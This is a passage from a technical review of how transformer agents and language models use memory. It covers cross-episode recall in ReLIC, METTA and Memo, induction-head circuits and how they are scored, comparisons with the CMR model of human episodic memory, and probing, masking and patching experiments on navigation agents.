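Overall success drops by only 3 points without shuffling, which suggests that the agent would mostly recall by content anyway. Nothing in the house moves, so old sightings stay accurate. But the drop doesn't show what any individual head does. A better test would be to take the agent trained without shuffling and shuffle its history at test time. If its success rate fell sharply, the agent must have relied on the order.

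The preference for content could become a weakness if objects moved. If the agent saw a bowl on the table in episode 3 and on the kitchen counter in episode 8, both sightings would match the target, and training on shuffled episodes would have done little to teach the agent to prefer the newer one.

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of recall more directly. Its agent is built to separate memory within an episode from memory across episodes. Within an episode, it stores information in the weights of a small network, which it adjusts at every step and resets at the start of the next episode. This departs from the strict definition of in-context reinforcement learning, though the rest of the agent's weights stay fixed. When an episode ends, the agent summarizes it in one vector. An attention layer then reads the summaries of all earlier episodes as an unordered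 set, so their order can't affect what it retrieves.

As an alternative to attention, Najar and colleagues tried a running average of the summaries:

$$c_e = \alpha\, c_{e-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar h_e,$$

where $\bar h_e$ is the summary of episode $e$ and $\alpha = 1/2$. After several episodes, the latest summary has half of the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the one from five episodes back about 3%. This is recall purely by recency. Attention can give nearly all its weight to the first episode if that is where the useful information is.

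Both methods did better than having no memory across episodes. On held-out robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, success stayed around 30% without this memory, while the standard design exceeded 50%. In a maze that gives a reward only at the goal, test success without the memory was near zero for the first half-million training steps. Removing the memory made little difference on the training tasks, which fits the finding that agents need their history mainly when they can't rely on memorised tasks.

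The running average often came close to attention but was less stable in the maze, which fits what each task requires. Every episode of a robot-arm trial shows which kind of task it is, so the latest is as useful as any other. In the maze, an agent may find the goal in one episode and miss it in the next, so it helps to be able to pick out the successful one. Najar and colleagues leave adding recency information to the attention layer for future work on tasks that change over time.

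They also tested the opposite ablation, switching off the updates within an episode but keeping the memory across episodes. Success in the maze fell sharply, and in a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent still did worse than the full version after 25 episodes. An agent that records too little during an episode has little to recall later, so by analogy, disabling ReLIC's intra-episode heads could damage its memory across episodes too, even if those heads never attend to an old token.

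### A memory without episode indices

In *Memo*, Gupta and colleagues repeated the masked-attention comparison on ReLIC's navigation task, with new training data and ten random seeds. The agent that couldn't attend to earlier episodes again did much worse than the agent with full access. This is the best available confirmation that attention to earlier episodes matters, although some of the same researchers worked on the first comparison.

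Their main agent can reach old observations only through its summary tokens. It still outperformed the full-context transformer, with a success rate 7.5% higher on average and an SPL 2.5% higher, while keeping about an eighth as many tokens. So a head doesn't need access to every old step if the summaries preserve what matters. More summary tokens don't always help. The agent did better with 32 tokens per segment than with 16, but worst with 64, possibly because the extra tokens held redundant information.

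Memo also has neither an episode index nor a built-in sink. Its agent's success shows that memory across episodes doesn't require either feature, even if both shape ReLIC's head types. Gupta and colleagues don't examine Memo's heads, so we don't know whether the heads fall into similar groups or whether some summary tokens act as a sink.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how much old experience the agent needs by starting to discard the oldest cache entries after 6,000 steps. The full-context transformer, which kept its latest 6,000 steps, deteriorated sharply. Memo kept 1,024 tokens, which cover about the same period, and did slightly better than when it kept all its summaries. Losing the oldest episodes therefore can't by itself explain the transformer's decline. The researchers did not adjust the position information in the shortened cache, which may have hurt the transformer's performance.

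Long contexts caused problems even when nothing was discarded. Both of their agents improved for about 10,000 steps and then got worse, whereas Elawady and colleagues report success rates above 50% up to 32,000 steps. The training data differed, so ReLIC's stability in long trials may not be a general property of the method.

### More context within an episode

In *Beyond Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to navigate to objects with contexts of 100, 300 or 500 steps and tested them with contexts of 100 to 1,000. Training with a longer context did not help, and at 500 steps it sometimes hurt performance. Each context lay within one episode, so the transformers had no earlier visits to the house to draw on. The result therefore concerns the kind of history that intra-episode heads read, and it need not contradict ReLIC.

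The setup may also have put long contexts at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues set the amount of experience between updates equal to the context length, so an agent with a 500-step context updated its weights fewer times over the same amount of experience than an agent with a shorter context. ReLIC's partial updates avoid this problem. Less frequent updates can't be the whole explanation, though, because agents with linear attention were trained in the same way and did benefit from longer contexts.

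Linear attention replaces the stored keys and values with a matrix of fixed size. In the simplest version, each step adds the product of its key and value to the matrix, and the head multiplies the matrix by its query. The output is

$$o_t = \sum_{u \le t} (q_t \cdot k_u)\, v_u.$$

This is still a weighted sum of values, but without a softmax, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. A head whose query matches nothing can therefore output almost zero without a sink. That alone helped little, since the simplest version was only marginally better than the transformer. The larger gains came from versions that correct or gradually erase what the matrix already holds. The best version reached an average success rate of 36.4%, against 30.1% for the strongest transformer.

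These heads would need a different classification. In the simplest version, each past step still has a computable weight, but the weights can be negative and have no fixed total, so they can't be read as shares of attention. When updates to the matrix correct or erase old entries, a step's influence also depends on everything the agent has seen since.

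## Heads that match repeated sequences

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If the context contains A B and later another A, the head attends from the second A to B, and the model becomes more likely to output B. The labels "intra-episode" and "inter-episode" describe the region a head attends to, while "induction head" describes a matching rule, so an induction head attends to whichever episode contains the match.

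*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) gives the definition of an induction head that later work builds on. The model's input is a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and make the model more likely to output it (copying). The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head could seem to complete a pattern by attending to any word that plausibly comes next.

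### The two-layer circuit

Suppose token A is at position 5, token B is at position 6, and A appears again at position 20. An attention score depends only on the vectors of the two tokens involved. Before any attention has taken place, the vector at position 6 contains B and perhaps its position, but nothing about A. The attention score from position 20 to position 6 therefore can't reflect the fact that B followed A.

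Two heads in different layers solve the problem together:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5 and writes A's identity into the vector there. The vector now represents "B, preceded by A".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 20 computes its query from the current token, A.
3. Its key matrix picks out what the previous-token head wrote. The key at position 6 therefore represents A, and it matches the query.
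4. Its value matrix picks out the token's own identity, so the head copies B to position 20.

This arrangement is called K-composition because the earlier head's output affects the later head's keys. The match doesn't depend on B, so the circuit works for pairs of tokens the model has never seen together.

Olsson and colleagues tested the need for two layers by changing how the model computes keys. They blended each key with the one before it:

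$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number for each head. One layer is then enough, because the key at B already contains something of A. One-layer models with this change became much better at using a long context, which ordinary one-layer models never did.

GPT-2 seems to have a second version of the circuit, in which a head in an earlier layer attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position, 5. The induction head then attends to position 6. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output helps form the induction head's query. It requires each token's vector to contain the token's position.

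Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* how ordinary training produces the K-composition version. They trained a two-layer transformer to look up labels in a list of item–label pairs and identified each step of the circuit in its weights. They also proved that the weights of a simplified model, starting from zero, can move in only 19 directions during training. Only three of these grew large: one for attending to the previous token, one for the match and one for the output. The time until the circuit appears grows with the square of the context length. It is unknown whether this holds for an agent with thousands of steps in its context.

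### The induction score

To find induction heads in a larger model, researchers measure how much attention falls on the right token. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, show the model a list of $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens twice and compute

$$\frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}.$$

The repeat begins at position $N+1$, which holds the same token as position 1. The induction target for position $N+1$ is therefore position 2, the target for $N+2$ is position 3, and so on. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.0007.

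The score does not measure whether a head copies the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that attend to the right token but make the model *less* likely to output it. A separate copying score can exclude such heads. One version is $\sum_k \lambda_k / \sum_k |\lambda_k|$, where $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps each attended token to the head's direct effect on the output. This score lies between −1 and 1 and is positive for heads that copy.

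Published scores differ so much that a common threshold would make little sense. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.01, and about 5% of heads in its models exceeded it. Bajaj and colleagues report *average* scores between 0.26 and 0.54 for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If these values are right, the average head in Mistral-7B puts half of its attention on the induction target, which leaves surprisingly little for attention sinks. The ranking of heads may still be sound, but the absolute values need checking.

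### How much of attention is induction

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, which is broader than in-context reinforcement learning. They measured it as the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, as induction heads appeared. Disabling these heads in small models without feedforward layers removed almost all of the difference. For their large models, with up to 13 billion parameters, they had only correlational evidence, and they noted that other multi-layer circuits might form at the same time.

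On ordinary prose, the classic rule, which picks the token after the latest occurrence of the current one, accounts for little of the attention. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks. Of the rest, the classic rule accounted for only 1.7%, and a similar rule that compares the model's internal states instead of the words accounted for another 1.7%.

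These are averages over every head and word, but a few heads specialise. One head in layer 18 put about half of its non-sink attention on tokens that followed a match. Oskin didn't disable any heads, so the census doesn't show how much the model's predictions depend on these specialised heads.

The census also shows that heads respond to longer matches. Let $m$ be the number of consecutive tokens, counting back from the current one, that also occur just before the attended token. The classic rule needs only $m = 1$. Oskin divided the attention on each token by the head's average attention at the same distance:

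| Length of match, $m$ | All heads | Specialised head in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 20.7 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 176.3 |
| 3 or more | 4.6 | 147.0 |

Of the 107 heads with a ratio of at least 3 for single-token matches, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches. This agrees with a replication by Redwood Research, published alongside the 2022 paper. In two-layer models, an idealised head that matched single tokens recovered about 65% of what the real induction head contributed, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%.

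Some heads can match passages that are not exact repeats. Oskin compared 16 heads that copy from far back in the text against a rule that chooses the longest match. Where the heads were right and the rule was wrong, the passage they chose usually shared no preceding words with the current one. Olsson and colleagues had already found an induction head that also translates, attending to the English word whose translation should come next in the French sentence. An agent with a camera would also need inexact matching, because its images rarely repeat exactly.

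### A comparison with human episodic memory

Psychologists study episodic memory with free recall, in which people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains both tendencies with a "temporal context", a vector that changes gradually as words go by:

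$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\mathrm{IN}}.$$

While someone studies a list of new words, the input $t_i^{\mathrm{IN}}$ is the current word's vector $f_i$. The number $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes, and $\rho = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ keeps the context vector's length at 1. With $\beta = 0.7$, the latest word has a weight of 0.70 in the context, the one before it 0.50, and the one before that 0.36.

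CMR stores each word together with the context that preceded it. Recalling a word brings back a mixture of the word's own vector and its old context, where $\gamma$ is the old context's share. The model compares this mixture with all the stored contexts, and the word whose context is most similar is the most likely to be recalled next. The table gives these similarities by lag, the distance in the list from the recalled word. It leaves out context left over from earlier recalls.

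| Lag | $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0$ | $\beta=0.7$, $\gamma=0$ | $\beta=0.7$, $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| +2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The last column shows the human pattern if we ignore lag 0, which is the recalled word itself. The column for $\beta = 1$ shows a perfect induction head, which always goes to the next item.

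*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the resemblance extends to the mechanism. CMR looks up a word's old context, much as the earlier head in Q-composition finds the word's previous occurrence and copies its position. CMR then looks up the word that goes with that context, as the induction head does. In both steps, CMR's memory is a matrix that works as linear attention. One difference is that CMR keeps updating its context, while a transformer's position encodings are fixed in advance.

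To compare CMR with real heads, Ji-An and colleagues gave language models a random list of 100 common words twice. For each head they averaged the raw scores, before the softmax, at each lag from −5 to +5. They then searched for the CMR settings whose curve $q$ came closest to the head's averages $\tilde\alpha$:

$$d_{\mathrm{CMR}} = \min_q \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{lag}}} \sum_{\mathrm{lag}} \frac{(q_{\mathrm{lag}} - \tilde\alpha_{\mathrm{lag}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\alpha_{\mathrm{lag}})}.$$

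A head counted as CMR-like if this distance was below 0.5. These heads were most common in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small, and the pattern was similar in the Pythia models, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Strong induction heads tended to fit well, as did a head that attended mostly to the earlier copy of the current word (lag 0). "CMR-like" is therefore a broader category than "induction head".

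The good fits are less impressive than they look, because CMR has four adjustable numbers to fit only eleven points. Ji-An and colleagues compared it with a bell curve, which also has four, and found average distances of 0.05 to 0.12 for CMR and about 1.0 for the bell curve. But if the variance in the formula is taken across lags, a flat line would also score 1. A narrow bell curve centred on lag +1 should fit a typical induction head much better than a flat line does, so the bell curve's poor score may be due to a problem in how it was fitted.

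Ji-An and colleagues also disabled the 10% of heads with the smallest CMR distance and measured the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of 2,000 web texts. In most models, this reduced the benefit of context more than disabling the same number of random heads did. The effect was clearest in models that already used context well, such as GPT-2 and Qwen-7B. The result is evidence that these heads matter, but it doesn't show that their human-like curve is the reason, because many of them are induction heads and plain copying of the next token could explain it. The researchers caution that other properties of the heads may be responsible and that the remaining heads can compensate for the disabled ones.

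Later studies have confirmed that induction heads affect recall, but they give less support to the comparison with humans. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* gave models 500 random tokens, then repeated the middle one. Disabling induction heads eliminated the models' preference for neighbouring tokens, while disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers had much less effect. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), disabling up to 100 induction heads often disrupted retrieval of a single target episode from the context ("episode" in the memory-research sense, not an attempt at a task).

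Bajaj and colleagues ran the 500-token test on four larger model families, averaging across 5,000 random orders. Most models showed a single peak at lag +1, whereas people's recall falls gradually on both sides. The original version of Mistral peaked at lag 0, and Llama was nearly flat. A head's raw scores can follow a graded curve even when the output doesn't, because the softmax exaggerates differences between scores, turning a lead of 3 into a 20-fold difference in weight. The resemblance to people may therefore exist inside some heads but not in what the model recalls.

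The same study confirms that induction heads help repeat a sequence. As the number of disabled induction heads rose from 1 to 100, the probability of the next token in the list fell from 4.3% to 1.4% in the instruction-tuned Mistral and from 0.42% to 0.02% in Qwen. Disabling random heads usually raised this probability, which suggests that some other heads work against copying.

### An induction head that crosses an episode boundary

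In the invented Dark Room trial, the agent reaches cell (6,5) at position 5, in episode 2, then moves up and finds the goal. At position 8, in episode 3, it is in (6,5) again. A previous-token head will have written "(6,5)" into token 6, so an induction head that matches on cells attends from position 8 to token 6. That token contains the action "up" and the reward of 1, which is the information the agent needs to reach the goal again.

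At this step, the head is both an induction head and an inter-episode head. The two labels need not both apply at other steps. Suppose the agent moves up, so that position 9 is cell (6,6) in episode 3.

| Reading position | Cell | Earlier match | Attends to | Episode of attended token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (5,5) | 1 | 2 | earlier |
| 5 | (6,5) | none | sink or other tokens | – |
| 7 | (5,5) | 1 and 4 | 2 and 5 | earlier |
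| 8 | (6,5) | 5 | 6 | earlier |
| 9 | (6,6) | 6 | 7 | current |

In the last row, the match is at the end of an episode. The token after position 6 is the start of episode 3, so the head attends within the current episode and retrieves only the agent's return to the centre. A region-based score would count this step as intra-episode, although the head follows the same rule in every row.

At position 7, the single-cell rule finds two matches that led to different moves. Longer matches are more specific. The agent's last two cells at position 8 are (5,5) and (6,5), the same as at positions 4 and 5, so a two-step match also leads to token 6.

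Copying alone doesn't make the agent improve. If the agent had moved down from (6,5) in episode 2 and found nothing, the head would still have retrieved that move. Later layers have to use the reward in the token to decide whether to repeat the action or try another. The navigation agent's object-detection head follows a different rule, because it attends to a sighting of the target and not to what came after.

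### Building induction heads into agents

Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, tested whether agents learn faster if they have such a head from the start. They took the algorithm distillation method of Laskin and colleagues, which trains a transformer on the learning histories of other agents, and added a layer with fixed attention. Its weights follow the rule

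$$A^{(n)}_{ij} \propto \mathbf{1}\left[x_{i-k} = x_{j-1-k}\ \text{for}\ k = 0,\dots,n-1\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the item at step $i$ and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (The published formula numbers $k$ from 1, which read literally would leave out the current item.) The head divides its attention equally among all tokens that follow a match of length $n$. It has no queries or keys to learn. Training adjusts only what the layer does with the tokens it retrieves.

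An item can be either the agent's state alone or the last action, reward and state together. The context holds at least two episodes, so items from different episodes can match. Camera images of the same place differ slightly, so another network first reduces each image to a 4 × 4 grid of codes. Two images match only if all 16 codes are equal.

The main result comes from Key-to-Door, a grid in which the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, each worth a reward of 1. With the added layer, agents trained on 100 tasks reached a return of about 1.8 out of 2 on unseen tasks. That is close to the original method's result, which Zisman and colleagues read off a published graph. They put the data needed at:

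| | Histories | Episodes per history | Steps per episode | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 2,048 | 2,000 | 50 | 204.8 million |
| With the added layer | 750 | 200 | 50 | 7.5 million |

The ratio is the reported factor of 27. Most of it comes from using 200 episodes per history instead of 2,000. The step counts also assume that every episode lasts the maximum 50 steps, and the original experiment wasn't designed to find the smallest sufficient dataset. A better comparison is with the original method retrained on the same reduced data, which levelled off at a lower return. In another direct comparison, the added layer needed 128 training goals to match the original method's performance with 512.

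A control experiment in a 3D version of Dark Room shows that the matching itself improves the agent's score. When Zisman and colleagues shuffled the layer's attention so that it pointed to the wrong tokens, the agent scored 0.51, about the same as the 0.52 without the layer. With correct matching, scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.76. Allowing matches of two or three items made no clear difference, whereas Mistral-7B responded strongly to longer matches.

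These scores are the expected best result from a random search over training settings, so they measure how easy it is to find a good agent, not how well a typical one performs. The environments are small, and even in Dark Room no agent generalised from 10 training goals. Zisman and colleagues presented the work at a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning and left larger environments and continuous sensor readings to future research.

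The experiment shows that having an induction head helps an agent, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. With enough data, agents trained with the original method reached a similar return without the added layer. They may have learned induction heads of their own or worked out the goal's location in some other way, but none of the experiments examined their internals. The added layer could also remove the need for the other heads to learn the rule, in which case an agent with the layer would be a poor guide to what agents without it develop.

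Olsson et al. and Muşat et al. provide the missing evidence for transformers trained on text and on lists of pairs, but an agent is trained on different data and with a different objective. One could compute the induction score for a trained agent on a context that contains the same path twice. The agent should be able to walk this path, because a random sequence of cells would include impossible jumps. Ablating the highest-scoring heads, as suggested for inter-episode heads, would then show whether the agent relies on them to improve.

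## What memory tokens contain when a head reads them

An attention map shows which tokens a head reads, but not what earlier layers have added to them. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer to navigate and examined its stored tokens layer by layer. They found that the tokens hold the results of computations as well as records of experience.

### A single record of exploration

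The transformer has three layers. Its context is a record of an agent exploring an unfamiliar environment, and each memory token describes one transition: a location, the action taken there, the next location and the reward. A separate query token gives the agent's current location, and the model learns to output the best action to take there.

Some of the environments are 5 × 5 grids and others are tree mazes with seven layers. If every junction in such a maze has two branches, the maze has 127 locations, 64 of which are dead ends.

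The model receives each location as a sensory code, a vector of numbers, and the codes in the test environments are new to it. It therefore can't rely on having learned that one code lies to the left of another, and has to work out the layout from the transitions in its context. Fang and Rajan report that the model learns this structure in context, and that its internal representations of different environments align even though the sensory codes differ.

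The model did not choose the moves recorded in this context, and it gets no second attempt. In ReLIC, by contrast, the context is a series of the house-searching robot's own episodes. The labels "intra-episode" and "inter-episode" therefore don't apply here, and the experiments can show what a head obtains from an old token but not how an agent improves from one attempt to the next.

### Probing the tokens

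Fang and Rajan trained linear probes on both the query token and the memory tokens. In an invented maze, for example, location A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and G, with the reward at F. The memory token for the move from A to C starts out with the codes for A and C, the action and a reward of 0, none of which indicates that the move leads towards F. If a probe can't decode whether the move is on the way to the reward from the original token, but can after the second layer, the network must have added that information.

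Comparing the probe's accuracy across layers is more informative than its accuracy at any one layer. In a full seven-layer maze with the reward at a dead end, only 6 of the 126 links are on the path from the top to the reward. If the record covered every link equally, a probe that always answered "not on the path" would be correct about 95% of the time.

### Tracing a choice back to its memories

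Since a probe may find information that the model never uses, Fang and Rajan also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. It starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as all zeros, changes it gradually into the real input $x$, and adds up the effect of each input number along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

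Here $F$ is the output of interest, such as the score of the chosen action. Summing over the numbers in one memory token gives that memory's contribution, and the contributions of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

An ordinary gradient can miss an important input if the model is already confident. Suppose the probability of going left is $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and a memory has raised $x$ from 0 to 6. The probability is now 0.998 and the gradient at $x = 6$ is only 0.0025, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives a contribution of 0.015. Integrated gradients give 0.498, which matches the rise in probability from 0.5.

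The result depends on the baseline. A memory token made of zeros is unlike anything in training, so the model may behave oddly near the start of the path from $x'$ to $x$.

Integrated gradients and attention weights can disagree about which memories matter. Suppose an early layer copies the information that F holds the reward into the token for A→C, and the query token later attends to A→C. The last layer's attention map will show only A→C. Integrated gradients trace the whole calculation back to the input, so they also assign credit to the memory of finding the reward at F. When a memory gets substantial credit but little attention from the query, that is a sign that its information arrived through another token.

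Fang and Rajan also measured attention as a function of spatial distance, which shows whether a head attends more to memories of nearby places. The total attention at each distance needs the same correction as the attention share of an episode, because some distances have far more locations than others. From the top of a seven-layer maze, 64 of the 127 locations are exactly six steps away. Even after the correction, the measure describes only where a memory comes from.

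### Masking tests for necessity and sufficiency

Fang and Rajan tested whether a layer needs a particular group of memories by masking its attention to them, and whether that group is enough by masking its attention to all the others.

If a head gives the group $M$ a total weight of $m$, its normal output is

$$o = m\,\bar o_M + (1-m)\,\bar o_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\bar o_M$ and $\bar o_{\text{rest}}$ are the weighted averages of the values inside and outside the group. With a plain softmax, masking the group changes the output to $\bar o_{\text{rest}}$, and restricting attention to it changes the output to $\bar o_M$. The two tests can have four joint results:

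| Model with the group masked | Model restricted to the group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| fails | works | The layer needs this group and nothing else |
| fails | fails | The layer needs this group and other memories |
| works | works | Other memories hold the same information |
| works | fails | The layer doesn't need this group |

The case in the third row is likely in practice because an explorer often passes the same place several times. Masking one memory of a place leaves the others readable, so a fair test has to mask all of them.

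Masking some tokens also gives the remaining ones more weight, as happens when a language model loses its attention sink. The later layers may then receive outputs they have not learned to handle, and this alone could cause a failure after masking. Masking a different group with a similar total weight would help rule this out, though a head that concentrates on a few memories may not have such a group.

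### What each layer needs

In the gridworld, the model fails when Fang and Rajan mask the memories near the query location in layer 2, and also when they mask those near the goal. So neither group can be enough on its own when the two places are far apart, since restricting the layer to one group would mask the other.

This pattern fits a simple geometric strategy. In an open grid, an agent at $(x_q, y_q)$ that knows the goal is at $(x_g, y_g)$ only has to reduce one of the two differences, $x_g - x_q$ or $y_g - y_q$. It needs to locate both places on the same map, but not the places in between. Memories near the query and the goal would help it locate them, because the sensory codes are new and the agent has to get their positions from the record.

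A tree maze has no such shortcut, because two dead ends can be close together on a drawing but many steps apart along the maze's paths. The results also differ, in that the last layer needs only the memories that involve the current location. Fang and Rajan conclude that by this layer, these memories carry a tag that marks the path to the reward. In earlier layers, the model has worked backwards from the goal, linking each transition on the path to the one before it.

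In the invented maze, this process would start from the move C→F, which has the reward, and then tag A→C because it leads to C. The model can then choose correctly from any location:

| Current location | Steps to reward | On the path from A to F | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | yes | down to C |
| B | 3 | no | up to A |
| C | 1 | yes | down to F |
| D | 4 | no | up to B |
| E | 4 | no | up to B |
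| G | 2 | no | up to C |

The rule behind the last column is to follow a tagged move down if there is one and otherwise to go up. It works in any tree because the only way out of a branch that doesn't contain the reward is through its top. The agent needs only the memories of its current location.

The restriction test alone leaves open another possible explanation. The mask applies only to the last layer, so the query token could have picked up the reward's location directly in the two earlier layers. The query would then carry the decisive information into the last layer, and the memories of the current location would only show which moves are possible. The probes help here because they also examine the memory tokens. A more complete test would block the query's access to all other locations in *every* layer while still letting the memory tokens attend to one another.

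### The same attention with different contents

The token a head attends to therefore doesn't reveal what information the head obtains from it. At location A, the last layer attends to the memory of moving from A to C. The model needs a fact from that token about F, which is two steps away and does not appear in the original record of the move. An observer with only the attention map might conclude that the model was recalling an earlier visit to A.

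This limits what we can infer from the goal-swap test in ReLIC, in which a head's attention moved to past sightings of the new target. The test shows which steps the head attended to, but not what the tokens from those steps contained when the head read them. A token from a sighting may contain little more than the image and odometry, or it may also contain information about how that spot connects to the rest of the house.

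In ReLIC, a token from episode 2 can combine information from episodes 1 and 2, but the causal mask prevents it from later being tagged with something the robot found in episode 5. The agent would have to attach that result to a newer token. In a causal version of the tree maze, only memories formed after the explorer found the reward could carry the tag, so the explorer would have to walk parts of the path again.

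The masks also suggest how to test a single memory in ReLIC, such as the only sighting of a bowl. A researcher could mask it in three ways:

1. Mask it from the current step in the last layer only.
2. Mask it from the current step in all four layers.
3. Mask it from every later step in all four layers and recompute their keys and values.

If the second mask does no harm but the third makes the agent lose the bowl, the information must have reached the agent through intermediate tokens. If the second mask is enough to make the agent lose the bowl, the agent relies on reading the sighting directly. An attention map of the last layer could look the same in both cases. The test requires that the bowl was in view at only one step, or at a few steps that the researcher masks together, because neighbouring images would otherwise supply the same information.

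### Changing a memory's contents

Masking removes a token's record and any computed result together, but activation patching can separate them. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one internal vector from the second run into the first, and measures how much the output changes.

In the invented maze, one run could have the reward at F and the other at D. The move from A to C is the same in both runs, so its token starts out the same. The researcher would take this token's vector after the second layer in the D run and copy it into the same position in the F run. If the model at A then stops choosing C, the earlier layers must have computed and stored something in the token that caused the change. The reverse experiment, patching the token for A→B, should make the model more likely to choose B.

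Joseph Bloom used activation patching on MemoryDT, an early gridworld agent, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023). MemoryDT is a decision transformer, a model trained to predict the actions in recorded episodes. Its input includes a "reward-to-go" token that specifies how much reward the episode should bring. It has three layers with eight heads each and a context of only 26 tokens, or about nine time steps. At the start of an episode it sees a key or a ball, and at the end of a corridor it must turn towards the matching object.

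Bloom's attention maps changed considerably with the requested reward. In one first-layer head, observation tokens attended to the starting observation whether the requested reward was 0.90 or 0, but at 0, later action and reward tokens also attended strongly to one of the reward tokens. Bloom also replaced the key with a ball at the start and patched activations between the two runs. He found that information about the object moved directly from the starting observation to the observation where the model chose its turn.

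A follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), identified what the starting token contained. Each observation token is a sum of learned vectors, one for every object at every position in view. A single direction separated keys from balls across the six vectors representing the first object from different viewpoints. Adding two decoy objects of the opposite kind to the starting token typically shifted the model's left–right preference 80% to 90% as far as swapping the object did. Moving the token along the key–ball direction had a very similar effect, which is good evidence that the model uses this direction.

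The direction is already present in the token before the first attention layer, so it is part of the record. It is unclear whether MemoryDT also computes the correct turn early and stores it. The first observation shows both the instruction and the two targets, so its token could hold the decision by a later layer. The 2023 work left the circuit that combines the instruction and the targets for later study.

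### Neither value learning nor path planning?

Fang and Rajan compare their model with the two standard families of reinforcement learning methods. A value-based method estimates the future reward from each location or action and picks the action with the highest estimate. A planning method uses a model of the environment to work out a path before acting. Fang and Rajan conclude that their transformer uses neither method in its standard form, because they did not find the value estimates or the planned path that these methods would need in their tests.

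Tagging the path to reward differs from value learning because two locations can have the same value when only one is on the path. If value is multiplied by 0.9 with each step from the reward, A and G in the invented maze both have a value of 0.81, because both are two steps from F. Only A is on the path, so a probe for the tag should give different results for A and G, while a probe for value should give the same result. In a seven-layer maze, the dead end next to the reward would have no tag, even though its value is much higher than that of the top of the maze.

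A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network could encode value non-linearly or only for the locations that matter to the present choice. The model is also trained only to output the best action, so it has little need to compute values. An agent trained with PPO does learn to predict future reward, so it could well hold value estimates where Fang and Rajan's model does not.

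Fang and Rajan's results count against planning at the moment of choice, but support something close to planning in advance. They tested for a planned path in the query token's vectors at the time of the decision, where a model that simulated a path forward from its current location, step by step, would probably leave traces. In their own account of the maze, however, the model works backwards from the goal through known transitions, which is a recognised way to plan. It does this in the memory tokens, before the query token uses the result.

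A process that moves information back one step per layer can cover at most three steps in three layers, but a reward at the bottom of a seven-layer maze is six steps from the top. Neither step-by-step value updates nor tagging one move at a time can therefore explain correct choices at the top. The model must cover more than one step per layer. It could repeatedly join stretches of the path, covering two moves after one layer, four after two and eight after three. Or it could use the aligned representations, in which a location's place in the tree may already indicate which locations lie above it.

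### Attention layers that update value estimates

Several theoretical papers show that attention layers *can* carry out value learning if their weights have the right form. The method they build on is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After a move from location $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it computes the TD error

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,v(s') - v(s),$$

where $v$ is the current value estimate and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A positive error means the move turned out better than expected, and the method raises $v(s)$.

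*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) began this line of work with linear attention. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended it to the softmax attention that most transformers use. In its construction, each layer performs one round of updates on all the transitions in the context.

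Every token contains a location's features, the reward for leaving it and two spare entries that start at zero. One entry stores the value estimate for that location, and the other stores the discounted estimate for the next location. Each layer then works as follows:

1. The head compares tokens by their location features, so each token attends mainly to transitions that began at the same location.
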